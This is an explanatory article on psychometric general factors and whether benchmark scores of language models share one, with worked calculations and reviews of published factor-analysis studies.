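# Is There a General-Capability Factor Inside Language Models?

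## What a general factor is and how it is calculated

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Current models answer questions, write software and prove theorems by making these predictions one after another. Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on others, even when one covers chemistry and another covers legal reasoning. This pattern is regular enough that a single number per model captures much of the difference between models.

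The question is whether anything inside a model corresponds to that number. Better models might have more of a single property that helps with nearly every task, or the number might only be an average of many separate skills that happen to improve together. The answer affects how much a tester can infer from one score about another, and whether a developer can remove a dangerous skill without damaging the model's other skills.

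Psychologists have argued over the same question about people for more than a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The argument began with *General Intelligence* (1904), in which Charles Spearman took the examination results of boys at an English preparatory school, a ranking of their musical ability, and their results on a hearing test in which each boy wrote down which of two tones was higher. He calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people who do well on one measure tend to do well on the other.

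| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Musical ability even correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with an ear for pitch (0.40). Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. It also appears outside English schools. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive.

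Spearman also noticed that the correlations in his table shrink fairly steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. This pattern would appear if every subject drew on one common source, Classics heavily and music lightly, and the subjects shared nothing else. He concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate only because they all depend on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He attributed the rest of each score to abilities specific to the subject.

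Later evidence contradicted that strong version. In larger and more varied collections of tests, scores still correlated with one another after psychologists subtracted the common part, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Most psychologists now describe abilities as a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top and narrower group factors (verbal, spatial, memory, speed) below it. In *Ten things I hated about intelligence research*, Deary (2003) estimates that the general factor accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance, or spread of scores across people, when a large sample takes a varied set of tests. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) found an average of 45.9% across 97 samples from 31 countries, totaling more than 52,000 people. The standard deviation was 12.9 percentage points, so the share varied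 considerably between samples.

A general factor is a single statistical dimension, calculated from correlations between test scores across many test-takers, on which every test loads positively. It describes differences between test-takers, so if everyone had the same scores, there would be no correlations and no factor, however high those scores were. The term doesn't imply any particular cause.

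### The calculation on three tests

Suppose a large group takes three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Test B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Test C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Statisticians first put the tests on the same scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The three tests together then have a total variance of 3. Principal component analysis, the simplest way to get a general factor, is a search for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise one could raise the variance at will by doubling all the weights.)

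The three tests are interchangeable in this table, so equal weights are the natural guess. Multiplying the table by equal weights gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 times the original weight in every row. When multiplying by the table scales a set of weights without changing their proportions, that set is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the squared weights sum to 1, the eigenvalue also equals the variance of the weighted sum. Here it is 2.2 out of a total variance of 3, so this first component accounts for 73% of the variance.

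The other 0.8 comes from two contrasts between the tests. The first gives test A a weight of 1, test B a weight of −1 and test C a weight of 0. Multiplying the correlation matrix by these weights gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the first row, −0.4 in the second and 0 in the third. Each result is 0.4 times the original weight, so the eigenvalue is 0.4. The second contrast compares C with the average of A and B and has the same eigenvalue, which brings the total to 2.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 3. The first component describes how good a test-taker is overall, and the two contrasts describe which tests they are relatively better at.

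A loading is the correlation between one test and the factor. In this example each loading is the square root of 2.2/3, or about 0.86. Squaring the loading gives 73%, the share of that test's variance that the component accounts for. A residual is a test score minus the part that the general factor predicts. Suppose someone scores 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations above average on the three tests. With equal weights, the prediction for each test is the mean of the three scores, 1.0, so the residuals are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. This person is above average on all three tests, and better at A than the general factor predicts.

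The same arithmetic works for any number of tests that all correlate equally. With k tests correlating at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r, and its share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/k. Ten tests correlating at 0.6 give 64%, against 73% for three, even though the tests are just as closely related. Three uncorrelated tests still give 33%, because the components split the variance equally, and eleven give 9%. A percentage of variance therefore means little without the number of tests. Spearman's six measures give a first eigenvalue of about 4.1, or 68%, which is higher than Deary's 40 to 50% but comes from a short list made up mostly of school subjects.

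### Components and factor models

Part of that 73% is an artefact of the method. Principal component analysis is an attempt to account for all the variance in the scores, including whatever belongs to one test alone: a skill that only that test requires, or plain luck on the day. A factor model keeps this part separate. It treats each score as a sum of two terms,

score = loading × common factor + test-specific part,

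and assumes that the test-specific parts do not correlate with one another. Two tests can then correlate only through the common factor, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. In the three-test example each loading times another must come to 0.6, so each loading is the square root of 0.6, about 0.77. The common factor takes up 60% of the variance instead of 73%, and it would still take up 60% if there were ten tests or a hundred.

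Revelle's textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* gives an example of six tests with unequal loadings on a single factor (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4). It calculates the correlations those loadings imply, then estimates the loadings from the correlations. The factor model recovers the loadings exactly and attributes 45% of the variance to the factor. Principal components analysis attributes 52% to the first component and inflates the weakest test's loading most, from 0.4 to 0.5.

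The choice of method also affects the residuals. In the three-test example, the component implies a correlation of 0.73 between any two tests, but the actual correlation is 0.6, so the residuals correlate negatively. (The residuals above, +0.5, 0 and −0.5, had to add up to zero.) Under the factor model, the correlation between residuals is exactly zero. A researcher who removes a first component and then finds that strength in one area goes with weakness in another may have found only the negative correlation that the method produces.

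A drawback of factor models is that we can only estimate a test-taker's standing on the common factor. Anyone can calculate a standing on a component, because a component is a sum of scores, but a common factor is something the model assumes lies behind the scores. With three tests, there are three known scores and four unknowns: the common factor and three specific parts. Even in the chapter's tidy six-test example, estimated standings correlate with the true ones at 0.94 rather than 1.

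Many researchers use the simpler method and still call the result a general factor. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, cites a review of ability research in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses took the first principal component. Major also moved the same eight tests between batteries of two, four and eight other tests, and concluded that general factors from small batteries are too inaccurate for theoretical work, especially those from principal components.

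Unlike a component, a factor model can also fail to fit the data. With three tests, a single factor almost always fits, because there are three correlations to match and three loadings to adjust. With four or more tests, there are more correlations than loadings, and a single factor may not reproduce them, which is how Spearman's original theory failed.

### Why a general factor always turns up

If every correlation in the table is positive, the first component must have a positive weight on every test. The variance of a weighted sum is a total over all pairs of tests, and each pair contributes the product of its two weights and its correlation. Suppose the weights that give the largest variance were negative on one test and positive on the others. Each pairing of that test with another would then subtract from the variance. Making the negative weight positive would cause those pairings to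 add to the variance without changing the squares of the weights, so the original weights could not have given the largest variance.

By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, any table with only positive entries has a single largest eigenvalue, and the weights that go with it are all positive. Krijnen (2004), in *Positive Loadings and Factor Correlations from Positive Covariance Matrices*, proved that positive correlations force positive loadings in a one-factor model. In a hierarchical model, they also force the lower-level factors to correlate positively with one another, which guarantees a general factor at the top. Shalizi concludes in the notebook page *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) that a general factor has to exist once the correlations are all positive and someone decides to use a factor model.

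Shalizi's objection to the general factor of intelligence is mainly that positive correlations between tests guarantee such a factor. Finding one therefore adds nothing to the knowledge that the tests correlate positively, and it does not show that they share a single cause. In his example, a data set on car models, the first component rises with price, engine size, weight, length and horsepower and falls with gas mileage, so it amounts to the size of the car. That is a good summary of the data, but no one supposes that a hidden size variable causes cars to have large engines and long wheelbases. He compares using factor analysis to find causes to telling the time by a stopped clock, which may show the right hour but gives no evidence of it.

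Shalizi concedes that the theorem does not settle how large the first factor must be, and tries to show that even a large one is unremarkable. He generated a thousand tables of random correlations between 0 and 1 for five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, about the same as in real intelligence tests. With six tests, the average fell to 43%. When he let the correlations range from −1 to 1, so that there was no positive manifold, one factor still accounted for 40%.

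These simulations are a good reason to be cautious about short lists of tests. They are a weaker argument that the human figure needs no explanation, because random numbers between 0 and 1 include many strong correlations, and strong correlations are what need explaining. When Shalizi limited the correlations to between 0 and 0.5, the average dropped to 29%.

### What the theorem leaves open

If the three tests above correlated at 0.05 instead of 0.6, the first component would still have equal positive weights, as the theorem requires. But its eigenvalue would be 1.1, and it would explain 37% of the variance, barely more than the 33% it would explain if the tests were unrelated. A general factor exists in both cases, but it would be useful only in the case where the correlation is 0.6. Its size depends on the test-takers and the tests, so researchers have to measure it.

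Shalizi argues that tests correlate because psychologists design them to and discard those that do not. The blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to him, lists batteries whose designers had no such aim. One is the 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, which its developers meant to measure several broad abilities rather than a general one. Its 29 subtests still all correlate positively, though some only barely, with the lowest correlation at 0.046. The post is partisan, but examples like this make it hard to attribute the whole pattern to test selection.

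The theorem also does not guarantee that different sets of tests will yield the same factor. Each set has its own first component, and two such components might rank the same people quite differently. Shalizi wrote in a footnote that factors from different sets of tests would agree only by luck. Repeating the analysis on new samples cannot settle this, because the general factor found in each dataset need not be the same one, as The Psychologist points out in discussing Warne and Burningham's survey. To find out, researchers have to give several sets of tests to the same people.

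In *Still just 1 g*, Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008) calculated a general factor from each of five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen, then correlated the factors with one another. Many of the tests measured perception and dexterity, and few were verbal. Every correlation was at least 0.95, apart from those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That battery consists of four very similar tasks about completing visual patterns. Deary reports a correlation of 0.994 between the general factors of a standard American military battery and a battery based on a quite different theory of how people process information.

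The loadings of single tests vary more from battery to battery than whole factors do. Major describes a 1987 study by Thorndike that added 17 tests, one at a time, to six different batteries. The median correlation between the tests' loadings in one battery and their loadings in another was 0.85, with a range from 0.52 to 0.94. How strongly a test loads therefore depends mostly on the test itself, but also to some extent on the other tests in the battery.

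The reply to Shalizi partly succeeds. In people, the general factor is large, and varied sets of tests produce nearly the same one. Neither result follows from the algebra. But the reply does not refute his claim about causes, because quite different mechanisms can produce a large and stable factor, including some with no single common cause.

### The parts of a transformer, and ablation

Spearman had only scores to work with, but anyone who has a copy of a language model can also look inside it and change it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron)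 then works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the list and add something to the list. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are the model's components. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads, 32 MLP blocks and about 350,000 neurons.

Ablation means switching off or replacing the activity of part of a model to see which abilities get worse. Suppose a model gets 90% of two-digit additions right and 80% of questions about capital cities. A researcher replaces one attention head's output with zeros, leaves everything else alone and asks the same questions again. If additions fall to 45% and capitals only to 79%, the model was relying on that head for addition and hardly at all for geography. If both scores fall by half, both tasks may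 depend on that head.

They may also share nothing of interest, because replacing a head's output with zeros can disrupt whatever the model is doing. Later layers have learned to work with the head's usual output, and zeros can be very unlike it. Many researchers therefore substitute the head's average output over many texts, which removes the information specific to the question and disturbs the rest less. A small drop in performance is also ambiguous, because another head may do the same job and compensate for the missing one. The researcher has to switch off both heads to find out.

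## How strongly test scores correlate across language models

To measure the general factor in language models, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then do the same calculations that psychologists do with people's test scores. The correlations between benchmarks are usually stronger than those between tests given to people, partly because of which models and benchmarks researchers include.

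### The first two studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first analysis of this kind. It used results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. The tasks included summarizing news articles, answering questions about a passage and solving math problems. The models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned during training. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. A procedure that balances good fit against a small number of factors indicated three, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modeling, based on the tasks that loaded on each. Language modeling here mostly means predicting the next word of ordinary text.

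Twenty-nine models is a small sample for a factor analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fit the data poorly. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks in nearly the same way. But two of the factors depend heavily on a few unusual models. On the reasoning factor, OpenAI's two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.58 and 3.11, while the next-highest model scored 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. On the language modeling factor, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the variance. A different selection of models could easily have produced different factors.

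Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed close copies, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Nine of them used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of subjects. All the correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73.

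They had planned to fit a hierarchy like the one psychologists use for people, with a general factor above four narrower ones: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. That model failed because it gave two of the narrower factors a negative leftover variance, which is impossible. A single factor did not fit well either. They then tried a general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. This version fit acceptably, and its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Because they chose this version after seeing the data, it is better evidence for a large general factor than for exactly one narrower ability.

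A first principal component of the same scores would have explained at least 75% of the variance, because it would also have included some of the overlap that the narrower factor accounts for.

General-factor scores correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. They rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

### Harder and more varied tests

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten harder benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would produce, and found one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance in a factor model, rather than a principal component analysis. Loadings ranged from 0.77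 to 0.94, with the highest for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They also adapted three tests that neuropsychologists give to people: Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern; a search for tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. For the ten models that took all three, total scores correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, so the neuropsychological tests and the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order.

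The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. These puzzles measure fluid reasoning, which in people is among the abilities most closely tied to the general factor. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model that accepts images, got about 49% of the puzzles right and GPT-5 about 28%, while random guessing would give 12.5%. The result suggests that skill with pictures is partly independent of other skills, but with only ten models, chance could have strongly affected the correlation. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.57 to 0.68, and three of the ten models did no better than guessing.

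*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of tests, including understanding video, playing games and operating a computer. Epoch AI's capability index combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. In the data behind that index, the first principal component captures about half the variance, and the benchmark weights largest in magnitude are all positive.

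A second component is barely larger than random data would give. It has positive weights on agent tests, in which a model uses software to complete a task in many steps, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's public emphasis on agents that write software.

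Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the scores of the five most similar models. This makes a model's estimated scores follow the pattern of its known ones, which probably enlarges the first component. It may also enlarge the Claude component, since the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models.

Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their exact scores. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so subject matter makes a small difference. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

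*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five core tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first principal component explained 90% of the variance, the largest share reported for general-purpose benchmarks.

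These percentages come from different methods and different numbers of tests, so the average correlation is a fairer comparison.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% (general factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about 0.75, from the loadings | 75% (single factor) |
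| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | about 0.88, from the first component | 90% (first component) |

The average correlation between tests in human batteries is 0.45 to 0.50, according to research cited by Ilić and Gignac. Epoch's "about half" would mean an average just under 0.5 if all its benchmarks correlated equally. Epoch's set of tests, the most varied, therefore gives a figure close to the human one, while the 90% figure comes from the shortest list of tests.

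### Is the factor shrinking?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined, as companies began to build different kinds of model. To support this, Krakauer divides the models into four periods and separately analyzes four tests (the core five without GPQA Diamond) in each.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
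| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The 64% comes from only four models, too few for a reliable estimate. When n test-takers take two unrelated tests, the squared correlation between their scores averages 1/(n − 1) by chance, which is 1/3 for four models. The first component of four unrelated tests would then explain at least half the variance on average, compared with a quarter in a very large sample. The 64% is therefore not far from what chance could produce, and it cannot show whether the factor has weakened.

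The second eigenvalue for the same period, 1.88, is also wrong. Four standardized tests have a total variance of 4, and the first factor's 64% share is 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the rest. The second eigenvalues for the two middle periods are higher than those in the paper's appendix by a factor of n/(n − 1), and the same correction would reduce 1.88 to 1.41. None of the appendix's seven parallel analyses supports a second factor. Krakauer could not run a parallel analysis on the four-model period and calls the two-factor structure there a descriptive observation.

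Another calculation in the paper adds models one at a time in order of release. On the four tests, the first component's share of the variance peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%, never falling below 90%. Krakauer objects that the older models in this growing pool hide what has happened among the newer ones. The objection is fair because a pool with a wide range of release dates will have high correlations whatever the newest models are like.

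The better evidence for a decline comes from all five core tests, where the figure fell from 92% for seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% for seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to diverging designs, arguing that models released within a few months of each other have almost no time trend. But the earlier period lasts 13 months, and a narrower range of ability among the later models could produce the same fall.

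In a one-factor model with five similar tests, if the first component's share of the variance is 92%, the average correlation is 0.90 and the general part of the variance is nine times the test-specific part. Halving the spread in general ability cuts the general part to a quarter of its size, which is 2.25 times the test-specific part. The average correlation then falls to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%, even if the relation between the abilities stays the same. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for the best models to score above the rest.

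### Negative correlations after removing the factor

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the five core tests and correlates the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. The paper interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs hidden by the general factor, such as between knowledge and code, or between grade-school arithmetic and competition mathematics. However, the subtraction would have produced an average close to −0.24 even without such trade-offs.

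The five tests have almost equal weights on the first component (0.44 to 0.46), so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average standardized score. A model's five residuals must then add up to about zero. A sum that is always zero has zero variance, and the variance of a sum equals all the separate variances plus the covariances between every pair, each counted twice. If there are k tests, and each residual has variance v and each pair has covariance c, then

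kv + k(k − 1)c = 0,

and the correlation c/v is −1/(k − 1). For five tests this is −1/4, or −0.25. With three tests, the same formula gives −0.5. The negative average is therefore very weak evidence that improving one ability costs a model another.

A residual correlation can be informative only if it differs from −0.25. The residual correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. This pattern may mean that some models are relatively better at hard problems and others at routine ones. But the contrast accounts for only about 7% of the variance, and parallel analysis does not distinguish it from chance. When Krakauer analyzed the periods separately, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from +0.92 to +0.13.

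Differences in difficulty could create the same contrast without any specialization. Strong models are already close to the maximum score on GSM8K but still have a lot of room to improve on GPQA Diamond. A straight-line prediction from general ability will be too high for them on GSM8K and too low on GPQA Diamond, so the residuals will have opposite signs.

Removing the effect of release date instead of the first component leaves all ten correlations positive, and even GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.47. A model that does better than expected for its date on one test tends to do so on the others, which is the opposite of what a strong trade-off would produce.

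### What makes the factor larger

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any sample that spans several years will have high correlations. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each core test. If we predict every score from the date and analyze only the differences from those predictions, the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation falls to 0.71. The factor is still large, and it passes parallel analysis.

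How strongly two benchmarks correlate depends partly on which models they cover, as an example from Epoch AI shows. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

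Scale, meaning the size of a model and of its training, works in a similar way. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in leaderboard data is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns built a statistical model that predicts abilities from size, then scores from abilities. When Kearns applied it to the leaderboard's results for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an approach based on principal components.

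Other estimates of the effect of size are more modest. Ilić and Gignac's correlation of 0.54 means that the number of parameters accounts for about 29% of the variance in general-factor scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) link about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size. These figures may be too low, because the number of parameters is a rough measure of scale that leaves out how much text a model learned from.

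Larger and newer models really do perform better across many tasks, so the effects of size and release date are not errors in the data, as those of a leaked answer key would be. Controlling for both narrows the question to whether a model that beats others of its size and date on one test also beats them on the rest.

Leaderboards also contain many near-duplicates, because anyone can train a published model a little further or merge it with another and submit the result. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries derive from a small number of base models. If 500 entries were versions of five base models, the effective sample size would be closer to five than 500, and the correlations would look far more certain than they are. Duplicates do not seem to have driven the average in Ilić and Gignac's study, because samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. But their final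 filter compared names and parameter counts, so many of the 591 models probably still share a base model.

Similar tests raise the figure further. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests combine MMLU questions on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts, and they correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of 83 models in six areas of creativity, one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance. Because all six areas concern creativity, a high figure is less surprising than it would be for a mixed set of tests.

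The ADELE team, which measures models against a list of abilities fixed in advance, objects more broadly that benchmark collections cover too little of what minds can do. They also argue that one to three factors are inconsistent with the "jaggedness" of current models, which do well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. The point about coverage is sound, but the one about jaggedness is weaker because a general factor describes only differences between models. If every model wrote good code and misread clocks, their abilities would be very uneven, but this would not lower any correlation.

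Benchmark scores also contain less random error than human test scores, and random error weakens correlations. Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that does not come from random error. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of 0.97 for their tests and suggest 0.75 to 0.80 as a realistic figure for a standard human intelligence test. Correcting for this error would raise the average correlation between human tests from 0.45–0.50 to around 0.6, which would close about half the gap to the language models' 0.73.

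A large first component can also have nothing to do with a general factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance in a table of 23 rows and 10 columns. The audit covers ten models, so the columns appear to be models rather than tests. In that case, the 95% means that tasks hard for one model are hard for the others. Ten identical models would give 100%, even though they would have no differences for a general factor to describe.

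### What makes it smaller

The factor shrinks when the range of models is narrow, as the calculation for the two periods of 2023 and 2024 shows. Adding a recent benchmark has the same effect when it excludes older models that were never tested on it. When MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is added as a sixth test, the number of models with complete scores in Krakauer's sample falls from 19 to nine, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 62%. The new test may differ from the others, but the loss of ten models could account for much of the drop.

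Saturated tests, on which the best models get nearly everything right, have a similar effect. If ten models all score between 96% and 98%, most of the differences between their scores come from luck or faulty questions, which have little to do with performance on other tests. An evaluator who compares only the newest models on old benchmarks will therefore find weak correlations, even if those models differ consistently on harder problems.

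### Why some studies find one factor and others three

Burnell and colleagues found three factors partly because of the tasks they chose. Three of the 27 tasks measure how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. These three and BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, form the core of the language modeling factor. Many of the 29 models had gone through instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. This tuning correlated at +0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modeling factor, since it moves a model away from simply continuing text. Leaderboards made up of questions and problems contain no language modeling tasks, so this factor cannot appear in them.

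The rest of the disagreement is largely about description. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, redistributing the shared variance so that each task loaded mainly on one factor. This divides up any general factor. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the first principal component of the same scores must explain at least 57% of the variance. The data therefore contain a large general dimension as well as three narrower ones.

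The three factors also correlate, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modeling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modeling. To reproduce these correlations, a single higher-level factor would need loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modeling, which would make it almost the same as comprehension. The correlations are very uncertain because they come from only 29 models, but they fit a hierarchy at least as well as three separate abilities.

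Hardy and colleagues fitted six such structures to more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks, then tested how well each structure predicted answers they had held back. A general factor plus one specific factor per benchmark did best, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, and 0.23 for a single general factor. The differences are small because a model's other answers on the same benchmark already reflect its general ability. Unrelated factors mainly don't account for the correlations between benchmarks. On a standard measure of misfit, they score 0.09, against 0.05 for the structure with both general and specific factors.

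*JE-IRT* (2025) reports a contrary result, also from individual questions. It assigns each model a position in a space of many dimensions and uses that position to predict which questions the model will get right. The variance among models spreads fairly evenly over those dimensions rather than concentrating in the first few. But the effective number of dimensions grows as the researchers add dimensions to the space, so it is not a count of separate abilities. Single questions also depend on many particular facts and skills, most of which average out in a benchmark score.

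## Four explanations of why abilities correlate

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the positive manifold in people: a single common cause, random sampling of many small elements, abilities that help one another grow, and a few processes that limit performance on many tasks. Each can produce a large general factor, but they imply different effects from damaging or training one part of a mind. Researchers can do both far more freely to a language model than to a person.

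### A single common cause

Spearman thought that the common factor was a real quantity, a kind of mental energy, and that people did well on many tests because they had more of it.

This idea has a consequence that anyone can check. With a single common factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so for any four tests

r₁₃ × r₂₄ − r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0,

because both products contain the same four loadings. This quantity is known as a tetrad difference. In Spearman's table, the correlation between Classics and Mathematics (0.70) times the one between French and Music (0.57) is 0.40. Classics and Music (0.63) times French and Mathematics (0.67) is 0.42. The difference is −0.02, close to the zero that a single cause would produce.

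Results from larger test batteries violated this rule, and later defenders kept the common cause but added narrower abilities below it. They have proposed many candidates for the common cause, including working memory, brain size and the speed of mental processing. Arthur Jensen, its best-known modern defender, favored processing speed or neural efficiency, as Krakauer recounts. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) write in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that several of these candidates play a large part in intelligence, but that psychologists do not generally accept any of them as the single cause. Jensen sometimes argued that the general factor may not correspond to any single process.

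Opponents object that a good fit shows only that the scores are consistent with a common cause, and that a century of searching has not found one. Defenders can reply that very different test batteries yield nearly the same general factor in people, as they would if they all measured one real thing. A common cause could also still be found. Van der Maas and colleagues, who reject the common cause, concede that a variable perfectly correlated with the general factor would be the best evidence against their own theory.

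In a language model, the common cause would be an internal general factor, a property inside each model that affects success on nearly all tasks. Differences in this property would explain the general factor found across models. The property might be how reliably a model uses information from earlier in the text, or how many steps of reasoning it can complete before making a mistake. Krakauer suggests the transformer design or the training objective, but nearly all the models in these studies share both, so neither can explain why one model outscores another.

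Models differ in size and in the amount of text they were trained on, and these differences could act through any of the mechanisms in this section. A larger model might have more small skills, higher limits on each skill, or more reliable shared processes, so a correlation between size and the general factor fits all four explanations.

### Sampling many small elements

Godfrey Thomson used dice to challenge Spearman's reasoning. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he treated the totals of dice throws as test scores and let different totals share some dice. Suppose one score is the total of six dice, and another is the total of three of those dice and three new ones. The two scores will correlate at 0.5, because half of each comes from the same throws. By choosing which dice the scores shared, Thomson obtained the steadily shrinking correlations that Spearman had found among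 schoolboys, without any general factor.

Thomson later replaced the dice with "bonds", small elements of the mind that could be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought. The mathematics requires only that there are many bonds and that they vary independently from person to person.

Suppose there are N elements, each with a variance of 1. Test 1 uses each element with probability p₁. Test 2 uses each with probability p₂, regardless of which ones test 1 uses. A person's score on a test is the sum of the elements that the test uses.

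- Test 1 uses about p₁N elements. The variances of independent quantities add up, so its scores have a variance of p₁N.
- Test 2 likewise has a variance of p₂N.
- The tests have about p₁p₂N elements in common. Only these make the scores vary together, so the covariance is p₁p₂N.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂.

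This correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each test, which is the pattern a single common factor produces. Each test's loading is the square root of the fraction of elements it uses, and every tetrad difference is zero.

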